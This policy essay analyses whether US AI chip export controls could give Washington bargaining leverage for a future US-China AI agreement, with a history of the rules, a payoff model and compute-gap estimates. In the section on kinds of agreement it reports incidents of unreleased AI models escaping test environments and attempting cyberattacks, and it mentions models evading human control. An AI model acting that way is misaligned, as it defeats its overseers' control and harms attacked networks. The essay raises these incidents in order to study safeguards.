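# Export controls as bargaining leverage for a future US–China AI agreement

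## What the chip controls restrict and what kinds of AI agreement are discussed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. American officials presented the restrictions as a way to keep powerful technology from China's armed forces. Some defenders now also argue that the restrictions give Washington something to trade for an agreement with Beijing to limit dangerous AI, and that enforcing them develops the tools for checking compliance. Critics, several of whom share the worry about dangerous AI, reply that the pressure makes Beijing less willing to agree to anything. The agreements under discussion range from a hotline to a treaty, and the controls consist of many rules that officials have rewritten almost every year.

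### Why chips matter and who makes them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Using the finished model to answer a question, called inference, takes far less, but a popular service does it around the clock. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit both jobs because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The computing capacity used for this work is usually called compute.

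The amount of computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of the time they are busy, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each manage 10^15 operations a second, busy 40% of the time for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A thousand of the same chips would take almost three years to do the same work. A developer short of chips can still train models, but they will be smaller or arrive later unless its engineers find ways to get more out of each operation. Chips are also physical objects that customs officers can count and stop at a border, which they can't do with an idea for a better algorithm.

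Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures both companies' chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for that memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chip factories buy their equipment from a handful of firms, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States.

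Much of this chain lies outside the United States, and Washington reaches it through a regulation called the foreign direct product rule. Fox Business' *What is 'FDPR' and why is the US using it* traces the rule to 1959 and explains that it lets the US government block the sale of a product made anywhere with American technology. The rule mattered little to the chip trade until Washington's first attempt to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, fell short. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that may not receive American technology without a licence. Suppliers replied that their goods were not American exports because they did not ship from the United States, as the analyst Gregory Allen recalled to The Wire China for its 2025 history of the controls. In 2020 the administration invoked the foreign direct product rule, and TSMC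 could no longer sell to Huawei freely. The same reasoning now covers Samsung and SK Hynix, because both make their memory with American machines.

The rule gives Washington legal reach abroad, but Washington has preferred to get its allies' consent. Dutch and Japanese officials hesitated for months over restricting their own toolmakers, and the White House went ahead without them in October 2022. Both countries agreed to follow in January 2023, though The Wire China reports that their restrictions stayed looser than the American ones. When Washington extended its claim over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries. So a president who wanted to loosen the controls as part of a deal with China could decide alone about Nvidia's chips but would need Dutch and Japanese agreement for some of the most important machines.

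### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send China chips above a performance threshold, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for factories making advanced chips. For logic chips made in these factories, the cutoff was 16 or 14 nanometres, a label for how fine the circuitry is. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories in any way. Officials would review most applications with a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau justified the rules by citing China's use of the technology in weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), military planning and human rights abuses.

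Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had stated a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) abandoned the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that for technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the bureau's officials repeated the phrase when they briefed the public on the new rules.

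The 2022 rules covered Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, because connection speed was one of the criteria in the rules. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size and is harder to design around. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, including sales to its subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) again gave military reasons, now in more detail, citing electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It gave facial recognition as the human rights concern.

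In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, and added 140 entities to the blacklist. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave two objectives, which were to slow China's development of advanced AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare" and to impair the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry.

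A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also put the weights of certain advanced models under export control for the first time. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips freely and many other countries faced national caps, though orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One purpose of the rule was to stop diversion, the movement of chips to unlicensed buyers or places. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a companion rule for chip factories, which followed the discovery that TSMC chips had ended up with Huawei.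 The other purpose, both commercial and strategic, was to have the world's AI run "on American rails", a phrase the law firm Mintz (2025) quoted from the White House's fact sheet.

The second Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The older controls on China stayed, but the administration made exceptions. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell China some chips in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026).

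None of the bureau's announcements of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and May 2025 mentions a future agreement on AI, and neither does Sullivan's speech. The reasons they give appear to be reasons for denial, meaning restricting a good to keep a rival weaker, with no intention of lifting the restriction in exchange for anything. An official who privately hoped to trade the controls one day would still have had good reason to leave that out of a press release, because Washington had long denied Chinese accusations that it used export controls for economic leverage, as the former enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod told The Wire China. But in 2025, after leaving office, Sullivan no longer had that reason to keep quiet, and he told the same publication that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation".

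The idea of bargaining with chips was circulating in Washington by then. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), which is based on dozens of interviews, describes a "strategy of leverage" that had some support among people who promote international AI safety standards. They hoped to influence swing states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by offering chips in return for concessions. The AI safety argument for restricting exports was that a race with fewer contestants is easier to manage. That is an argument for keeping other countries out of the race, and it does not require an agreement with China.

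### Five kinds of agreement

Verification means the methods each party uses to check that the other is keeping an agreement. An agreement needs more of it when a party would gain more by cheating or could hide the cheating more easily, and both tend to be true of more ambitious agreements.

Of the agreements under discussion, an incident hotline would require the least from the two governments. It is a standing channel through which one government can warn the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. The need for one became more concrete in 2026. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. If such a model attacked a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might well take it for an American operation, and a quick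 call could prevent retaliation. The calling government gives up some secrecy and pride by admitting that a company at home lost control of its product, but neither country gives up any capability. There is little to verify, because a government that keeps quiet about an accident leaves the other no worse off than it would be without the hotline. The exception is a dishonest call, in which a government blames a runaway model for an attack that it ordered. Before their September 2026 summit, the two governments were preparing a dialogue on AI risk and safety but had not settled its agenda, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

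A further step is shared testing practice, in which laboratories and government institutes in both countries would agree on which dangerous abilities to look for in a new model, such as helping someone make a pathogen or evading human control, and on how to measure them. Sharing tests and results can reveal sensitive information. A good test for help with pathogens contains hints about making them, and a rival can learn from a country's test results where its models are weak. As long as the parties only exchange methods, each can check whether the other's tests work by trying them on its own models, without inspections. If they also promise to hold back models that fail, compliance is harder to check, because only the developer can test a model that outsiders have not seen. The other party then has to trust the developer's report or demand access.

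The two countries have already agreed to limit one use of AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay, takes this agreement as the starting point for further cooperation. Verifying it from outside is close to impossible, because that would mean inspecting the other side's nuclear command system. But the agreement can work without verification, because neither leader has much reason to want an AI in control of nuclear weapons. Other limits would be harder to keep. For example, a promise not to use AI in attacks on power grids would give up a capability that military planners value, and the victim of an attack may never establish who was behind it.

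Limits on use also leave out part of the danger. Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named two risks for Presidents Trump and Xi to consider, weaponisation and runaway AI. A ban on certain uses addresses weaponisation but does little about a system that escapes its developers' control, since nobody chose to use it that way.

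Under a pacing agreement, both countries would limit how fast their most capable models advance. Goldstein and Salib note that by early October 2026 the leaders of the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slowdown. The United States would give up some of the lead that Sullivan wanted to keep as large as possible, and its companies would lose revenue. China would give up the chance to catch up by developing AI at full speed, so Goldstein and Salib think it will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling", in effect holding back China's AI progress, to get a mutual deal.

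A pacing agreement needs far more verification than the Lima accord, because a few months of secret progress could be a large advantage. Nobody can observe "pace" directly, so the parties would have to limit something they can count, such as the chips in a data centre or the operations in a training run, and let inspectors or instruments confirm the count. Even an accurate count would miss some progress, since better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

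The most ambitious proposal is a treaty that halts AI development above a threshold, defined by the number of operations used in training or by measured abilities. For as long as the treaty lasted, both parties would give up the wealth and military power that more advanced systems might bring. If those gains are as large as the treaty's supporters fear, a single hidden violation could give the violator a decisive advantage. Verification would have to cover secret data centres as well as declared ones, chips that China makes for itself as well as Nvidia's, and other countries where either party might place the work. If the threshold is based on abilities, a developer may learn that a model has crossed it only after training the model.

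Neither of these last two looked close in late 2026. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argued that the two countries were not ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about, and *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) likewise saw an opening only for narrower cooperation. Yet leverage over chips would matter most for those two agreements. Biden and Xi reached the Lima accord with the controls in force and a further tightening weeks away, which suggests that promises that require little of either side don't depend on chip concessions and aren't prevented by chip restrictions.

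The question is therefore whether the controls make the United States and China more likely to agree to limit their most capable models, and then to keep to those limits. The answer depends on what each government would actually give up, and on whether the pressure meant to bring China into negotiations also gives it reasons to refuse them.

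## What leverage is and how a chip control could supply it

Leverage is the ability to make another party accept terms it would otherwise refuse, by changing what it gets with or without a deal. A party rejects any deal worth less to it than its no-deal outcome, which is what it expects if the talks fail (negotiation manuals call this the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). For example, someone selling a car who already has an offer of $8,000 will turn down $7,500. A second buyer can still get the car for $7,500 by adding something the seller values, such as towing away her old motorbike, or by getting the first buyer to drop out. Whether a chip restriction helps bring about an agreement likewise depends on what Beijing expects to get without one.

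Without a pacing agreement, China would keep developing AI as fast as it can while the United States does the same. How attractive this outcome is to Beijing depends on how many chips Chinese laboratories expect to have, what their engineers can do with them, and how likely the race is to end in disaster for everyone. A chip control makes the outcome less attractive by reducing the number of chips. It can also make a deal more attractive, because the United States can offer the chips it has been withholding as part of the deal.

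A chip control gives Washington leverage only to the extent that it would hurt China less if China signed an agreement than if it refused. A control that would stay in force and do as much harm either way weakens China but gives it no reason to sign. So evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies doesn't by itself show that they give Washington leverage.

### Four uses of the same control

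Washington can use a restriction to deny China technology, as a bargaining chip, as a threat of harsher measures, or as the basis for a promise of relief. A control that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Denial aims only to keep a rival weaker, so it succeeds if the chips don't arrive, without requiring any concession. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from an American developer that competes with Chinese laboratories, argues for this use. It recommends tighter controls to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and also holds that talks with China on AI safety go best when the American advantage is large. But if the US intends to keep its lead, Beijing can't get the chips by agreeing to anything, so a control that succeeds completely as denial can fail as leverage.

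A pacing agreement is a partial exception. If both countries stopped training larger models, a chip shortage would hurt China less than it would in a race, though China would still need chips to run its existing models. Signing would therefore ease the pressure on China even if the United States lifted no export controls, and the US concession would be its agreement to stop training larger models.

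A bargaining chip is an asset or restriction that a government holds so that it can trade it for a concession. The Wire China reported that the controls became bargaining chips in trade talks under the second Trump administration. One was the restriction on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export rules. The administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in 2025 and reversed the decision a few months later. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the administration framed the reversal as a bargaining chip with China, and it was also an implicit admission that Chinese pressure worked, including pressure through licences for raw materials. The restriction was evidently worth something in a trade. Once Washington gave it up, the restriction no longer kept the chip from China, and Washington could not trade it again for a concession on AI.

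A month later the administration struck a 15% revenue deal with Nvidia and AMD. Fortune (2025) wrote that the deal made the control regime "something like a bargaining chip", but the money came from two American companies, and Beijing gave up nothing. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that using licences to extract deals from private firms could damage Washington's credibility and its leverage abroad.

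A threat by Washington to tighten controls further works only if the other government knows what would prevent the new restrictions and believes that complying would prevent them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule against remote access, which means renting controlled chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain an American licence or face restrictions on future shipments, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Shipments of covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless an American company runs the data centre.

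The rule could matter a great deal as a way to deny China compute. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. But the rule was poorly designed as a threat, because Washington acted before the leaders met and the announcement, as Reuters reported it, attached no demand that Beijing could meet to get the rule withdrawn. The only remaining threat is in enforcement, which Washington can still make strict or lax.

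China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November, China extended the pause on its own curbs on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further. Washington can therefore still avoid re-escalation by not going further.

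Relief is any loosening of the controls that Washington offers China as part of a deal. A promise of relief is useful only if China wants what is offered and expects to receive it. The H200, which Trump allowed to be sold to China in December 2025, shows how the first condition can fail. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, described the chip as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. It also noted reports that Chinese authorities would limit sales of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes. So a restriction can hold back Chinese AI companies, yet lifting it can be a weaker inducement than expected, because their government may have other plans for the chip market.

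Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. Any state that accepted the safeguards could buy the chips. The existing American controls contain no such condition, so a Chinese government that wanted to earn relief from them would not know what to do.

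The officials who run the controls also disagree over the four uses. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and most of the National Security Council staff favoured broader limits on China's access to chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted softer ones. Advocates of a tougher policy feared that Trump would use the new rule to bargain with Xi. Trading the controls away would defeat the aim of denying China chips, even if the US got what it wanted in return.

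### The argument on the EA Forum

In 2026 several people debated whether chip controls prepare the way for a pause in AI development on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Ales Ziegler started the debate after the H200 decision by asking whether partially lifting the controls was good or bad for humanity. People whose judgement he respected thought it was very bad, but he could not make sense of their arguments and was not at all confident of his own view.

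Ziegler began with the possibility that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is close. If so, he wrote, the right response is an immediate international pause, and the main obstacle is competition, above all between the United States and China. Neither country will stop alone, even if both can see where the race leads. Preparing for a pause therefore means building trust and avoiding hostile steps, especially on AI. He thought export controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that American superintelligence would turn out well and much less confident about a Chinese one, and he was not confident about either.

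His other argument applies even if superintelligence is a long way off. Governments usually reserve heavy trade restrictions for pariah states, and a country can become a pariah by attacking another, so the prospect of restrictions discourages aggression. If the United States imposes such a restriction on China when China has not attacked anybody, China has less to lose by becoming a pariah and therefore less reason to avoid a war.

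Peter Wildeford, who said he works on export control policy, replied that a cooperative pause requires leverage. He argued that China will agree to stop only if the alternative is "a race they're losing". If Washington first gives China equal access to compute, he reasoned, China will be in a great position to race and have no reason to pause. He wrote that a country disarms as part of an arms control treaty and does not hand over its weapons beforehand.

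Wildeford added that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage and that China has had years to adjust to them. He argued that easing them now would not restore the lost trust, because Beijing would still hold them against the United States, but would give up the advantage they had provided. He also rejected the point about pariah states, arguing that countries routinely refuse to sell strategic competitors fighter jets, nuclear technology or satellite parts without treating them as outcasts.

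Ziegler agreed that controls would make a lot of sense if the United States were trying to force a mutual pause on a China that wanted to race. But the Biden administration had no such plan when it imposed them, and Trump seemed even further from having one. Ziegler accepted that the controls add to the leverage a later government could use, but objected that a deal also requires trust. The United States already has plenty of leverage through its general power in the world, but the two countries have little trust in each other's intentions. Because the controls add leverage but reduce trust, they probably move the two countries further from a deal.

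Ziegler also argued that easing the controls would win back some trust. When Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, asset prices fell sharply, and when he partly withdrew them, prices partly recovered, even though investors had just seen how quickly he could change course. Ziegler ranked never taking a damaging step as best for trust, withdrawing it as second best, and persisting with it as worst. The US and China had repaired relations before, going from fighting each other in Korea in the 1950s to permanent normal trade relations in 2000. He also thought AI chips were less like fighter jets than like steel or oil, which armies need but which mostly have civilian uses.

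Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Asset prices rose again because part of the tariffs had been withdrawn, which doesn't show that investors believed Trump's next promise, and an AI agreement would depend on Beijing believing one. The recovery after Korea took almost half a century, too slow to reassure someone who thinks superintelligence may be near. American leverage also looked more limited in the 2025 trade war, when China's export controls on minerals helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times.

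Wildeford's claim that the damage is already done also has a gap. It may hold for the rules of 2022 to 2024 if Washington leaves them alone. But controls stop working if they aren't updated. Nvidia designed new chips around the first rules, and Chinese companies later rented computing power abroad. Washington has to keep adding rules to maintain the pressure, and the protest from China's Commerce Ministry in November 2026 suggests that Beijing sees each addition as a new offence, in which case each one does further damage.

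Elsewhere in the discussion, Erich Grunewald questioned whether the pause was the right test. He wrote that easing the controls might or might not be the best option for someone who wants only a bilateral pause, since unilateral concessions could also do harm. But he guessed that most defenders of the controls consider a cooperative pause very unlikely, undesirable or both, and value the controls for other reasons. A longer lead gives American developers time that they might spend on safety, and he thought superintelligence built in the United States would probably be safer and reflect better values.

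The two then framed their argument around plans described in an article by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Plan A is an international agreement. Plan B is to win a secure American lead and use it for safety, and the later letters stand for cases with less political will. Ziegler wanted to try Plan A first. Washington would propose an international framework and explicitly tie the controls to China's refusal to join, much as it tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. It would try to win outright only if China refused.

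Grunewald replied that a president might be able to choose that order but nobody else can. He said an individual has to assume that any of the plans might happen, with different parts of the American government pursuing different ones at once. He attributed the disagreement to two points. He thought the controls were very useful under Plans B and C, which he considered much more likely than Plan A, and he doubted that easing them unilaterally would do much to bring Plan A about. Ziegler conceded that the controls help with Plan B. He did not see how they help with Plan C, did not think the alternatives to an agreement were much more likely than the agreement, and feared that the controls would "poison the well" for later negotiations.

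In a later post, Ziegler tentatively argued that China is no more likely than the United States to accept permanent inferiority in AI. The realistic outcomes would then be a continuing race, perhaps with a few rules, or an equal ceiling on both countries' capabilities. Because China is behind, an equal ceiling would require the United States either to wait for China to catch up or to cut back its own systems. If he is right, worsening China's position in the race will not get it to sign a treaty that keeps it second.

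### When China would sign

An example with invented numbers shows what Wildeford and Ziegler each get right. Suppose racing without chip controls is worth 50 to China, and controls reduce this to 30. A pacing agreement that Washington honours is worth 45. If China signs and Washington breaks its word, for instance by developing AI in secret while China holds back, China ends up with 20. Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington keeps its word.

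Signing is then a gamble that pays 45 with probability p and 20 otherwise. China signs when the average payoff is at least as good as its no-deal outcome:

45p + 20(1 − p) ≥ no-deal value

The left side simplifies to 20 + 25p. With controls, the no-deal value is 30, so China signs if p is at least 0.4. Without controls, the no-deal value is 50, and China would not sign even if it trusted the agreement completely (p = 1), because the agreement would be worth only 45. This is Wildeford's argument that without the pressure, China would not accept these terms however good relations are.

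Ziegler's argument concerns p. Suppose Beijing would put p at 0.6 if there had never been controls. If imposing them lowers p to 0.5, signing is worth 32.5 to China and racing is worth 30, so the controls produce a deal. If imposing them lowers p to 0.35, signing is worth only 28.75, and China refuses. In that case, imposing the controls has undermined their use as leverage, though they may still work well as denial.

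With these numbers, the controls cannot prevent an agreement, because China would not have signed one without them either. The worse result that Ziegler fears requires a different starting point. Suppose that Beijing fears where the race leads, so that racing without controls is worth only 40 to it, and that the controls do less damage, reducing this to 30. China would then sign without controls if p were at least 0.8. If p would have been 0.85 without the controls and is 0.35 with them, the controls have prevented a deal that China would otherwise have signed. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether China, under no pressure, would prefer a trusted agreement to the race.

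The threshold for p moves as the other values change:

| Situation | No deal | Honoured deal | Betrayed deal | Lowest p at which China signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No controls | 50 | 45 | 20 | none |
| Controls, lifted under the deal | 30 | 45 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Controls, kept under the deal | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Tighter controls | 25 | 45 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Tighter controls that also worsen betrayal | 25 | 45 | 15 | 0.33 |
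| No controls, but Beijing fears the race | 40 | 45 | 20 | 0.80 |

In the basic case, the threshold falls by 0.04 for each point that the controls take off China's no-deal outcome. Extra pressure therefore makes a deal easier as long as p falls by less than 0.04 per point. If its no-deal outcome were worth 20, China would sign even when certain of betrayal, so enough pressure can in principle replace trust altogether.

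That last result favors the case for pressure because it keeps the value of a betrayed deal at 20. If Washington cheated, China would be back in the race with less time and under the same controls. If tighter controls lower the value of a betrayed deal as much as they lower the value of the race, from 20 to 15 and from 30 to 25, the threshold falls only to 0.33. Pressure still helps, but it also leaves China worse off if Washington breaks the deal.

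Beijing's estimate of p depends on more than the controls. A president who honours unrelated agreements raises it, and one who reverses chip policy every few months probably lowers it, even if the latest reversal favours China. The example also leaves out the American decision about whether to sign, and a bigger lead may make Washington less willing.

### What has to be true

For the controls to work as leverage towards a pacing agreement, five things have to hold.

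1. The compute gap, meaning the ratio between the AI compute available to the United States and that available to China, is large and will last. If Beijing expects to close it soon, its no-deal outcome climbs back towards the value without controls. Anthropic believes that the gap is widening. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

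2. With a gap of that size, both governments would prefer a deal to the race. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any terms satisfy both. Letting China catch up would make a slowdown attractive to Beijing and unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

3. Washington would really trade, and Beijing would believe it. Depending on the deal, it would have to give up the controls, its lead in the race, or some of each. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told The New York Times that Trump's faith in his own dealmaking often gets in his way, IANS reported.

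4. Beijing wants relief and can't cancel the pressure by other means. In favour of the first half, The Star's *The China trade deal can’t go soft on chips* (2025), an opinion column, points out that Xi repeatedly pressed Biden to ease the controls. The reported limits on H200 sales count against it, and China's hold over critical minerals counts against the second half.

5. The controls cost less in trust than they gain in pressure. In the basic example, this means that p stays at or above 0.4.

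The leverage argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They are probably not independent, since the wide gap that puts pressure on China may also make Washington less willing to make a deal. But they only have to hold when the two governments negotiate, which may be under another president. A defender can argue that the controls keep the option open until then, provided the gap lasts that long.

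Some defenders also argue that enforcing the controls builds the means to verify an agreement. This could be true even if the controls gave Washington no leverage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists steps that governments could take before any treaty exists, including tracking AI chips, tracing smuggling routes, and developing hardware that could confirm where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing. An export control agency has its own reasons to want all of these.

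*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume an ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. But the controls don't provide any of these abilities.

Verification would also change the signing condition. If China could catch American cheating early, a deal the United States broke might leave it with 28 instead of 20, and it would then sign at any p above about 0.12. Early detection would require Chinese inspectors or instruments to monitor activity inside American data centres. Export enforcement does not provide this, because it tracks chips that leave the United States or its allies.

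## How large the American compute lead is and how long it may last

Every current estimate gives the United States a large lead over China in AI compute, but the ratios range from about five to one to about 25 to one. Much of the spread arises because analysts count different things. Some count the chips that each country's companies produce in a year, and some count the chips installed on each country's territory, whoever made them. Others count the compute that each country's firms can reach by any route, including data centres they rent abroad. This last measure matters most for bargaining because it determines how well China would do in a race if talks failed.

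Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The newer B200 is two and a half times as fast, so it counts as 2.5. The unit leaves out memory and software, which can matter as much as speed. The H20 counts as only about 0.15, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at inference.

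### Chips produced, chips installed and compute within reach

The gap is widest in production. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times faster, so its output equals 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production, so Epoch AI based its Huawei estimate on the memory the company could get from Chinese factories, old stockpiles and smugglers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes more chips but reaches a similar result. It estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

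These figures compare Nvidia with Huawei, and neither company represents its whole country. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Huawei accounts for only about three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count.

Counts of installed chips give a smaller ratio. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws on public data about more than 500 systems. In early 2025 the United States held about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, or five to one. But a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, and the largest American sites have opened since then.

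Data-centre power capacity is a poor measure of how many AI chips a country has. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, but those figures include buildings full of ordinary servers. They also note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

Satellite images can at least show how big a particular site is. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They identified the buildings with dense cooling equipment, estimated how much heat that equipment could remove, and used this to calculate how much electricity the servers could use. They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building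 opened. Their estimate for the campus was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the world's largest site would more than quadruple over the 15 months to early 2028. This comparison shows how large a single training cluster each country can build, but it is a much weaker guide to national totals, since Horinger holds only about 3% of the compute that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms can use.

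ChinaTalk reached its total by estimating each route separately:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and sales estimates |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Simulation from reported cases |
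| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres abroad |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese AI models also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk compares this with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. If American firms could use all the compute that Chinese firms can't, the ratio would be about six to one, or between three to one and ten to one given the range for China's total. These ratios are slightly too high because some of the compute outside China belongs to neither country.

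Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives roughly seven to one without explaining how he got it. Both figures are within ChinaTalk's margin of uncertainty.

The national compute ratio overstates how much faster an American laboratory can work, because several laboratories share the American total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. That might make its research only 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split every problem into parts that run side by side. The difference would be smaller still if Beijing pooled China's compute in one project while American companies stayed separate.

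### What erodes the gap

More than half the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate comes from smuggling and remote access. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on enforcement.

Smuggling may be larger than ChinaTalk's central estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s, assuming each draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. A million is more than twice ChinaTalk's central figure, though still within its range.

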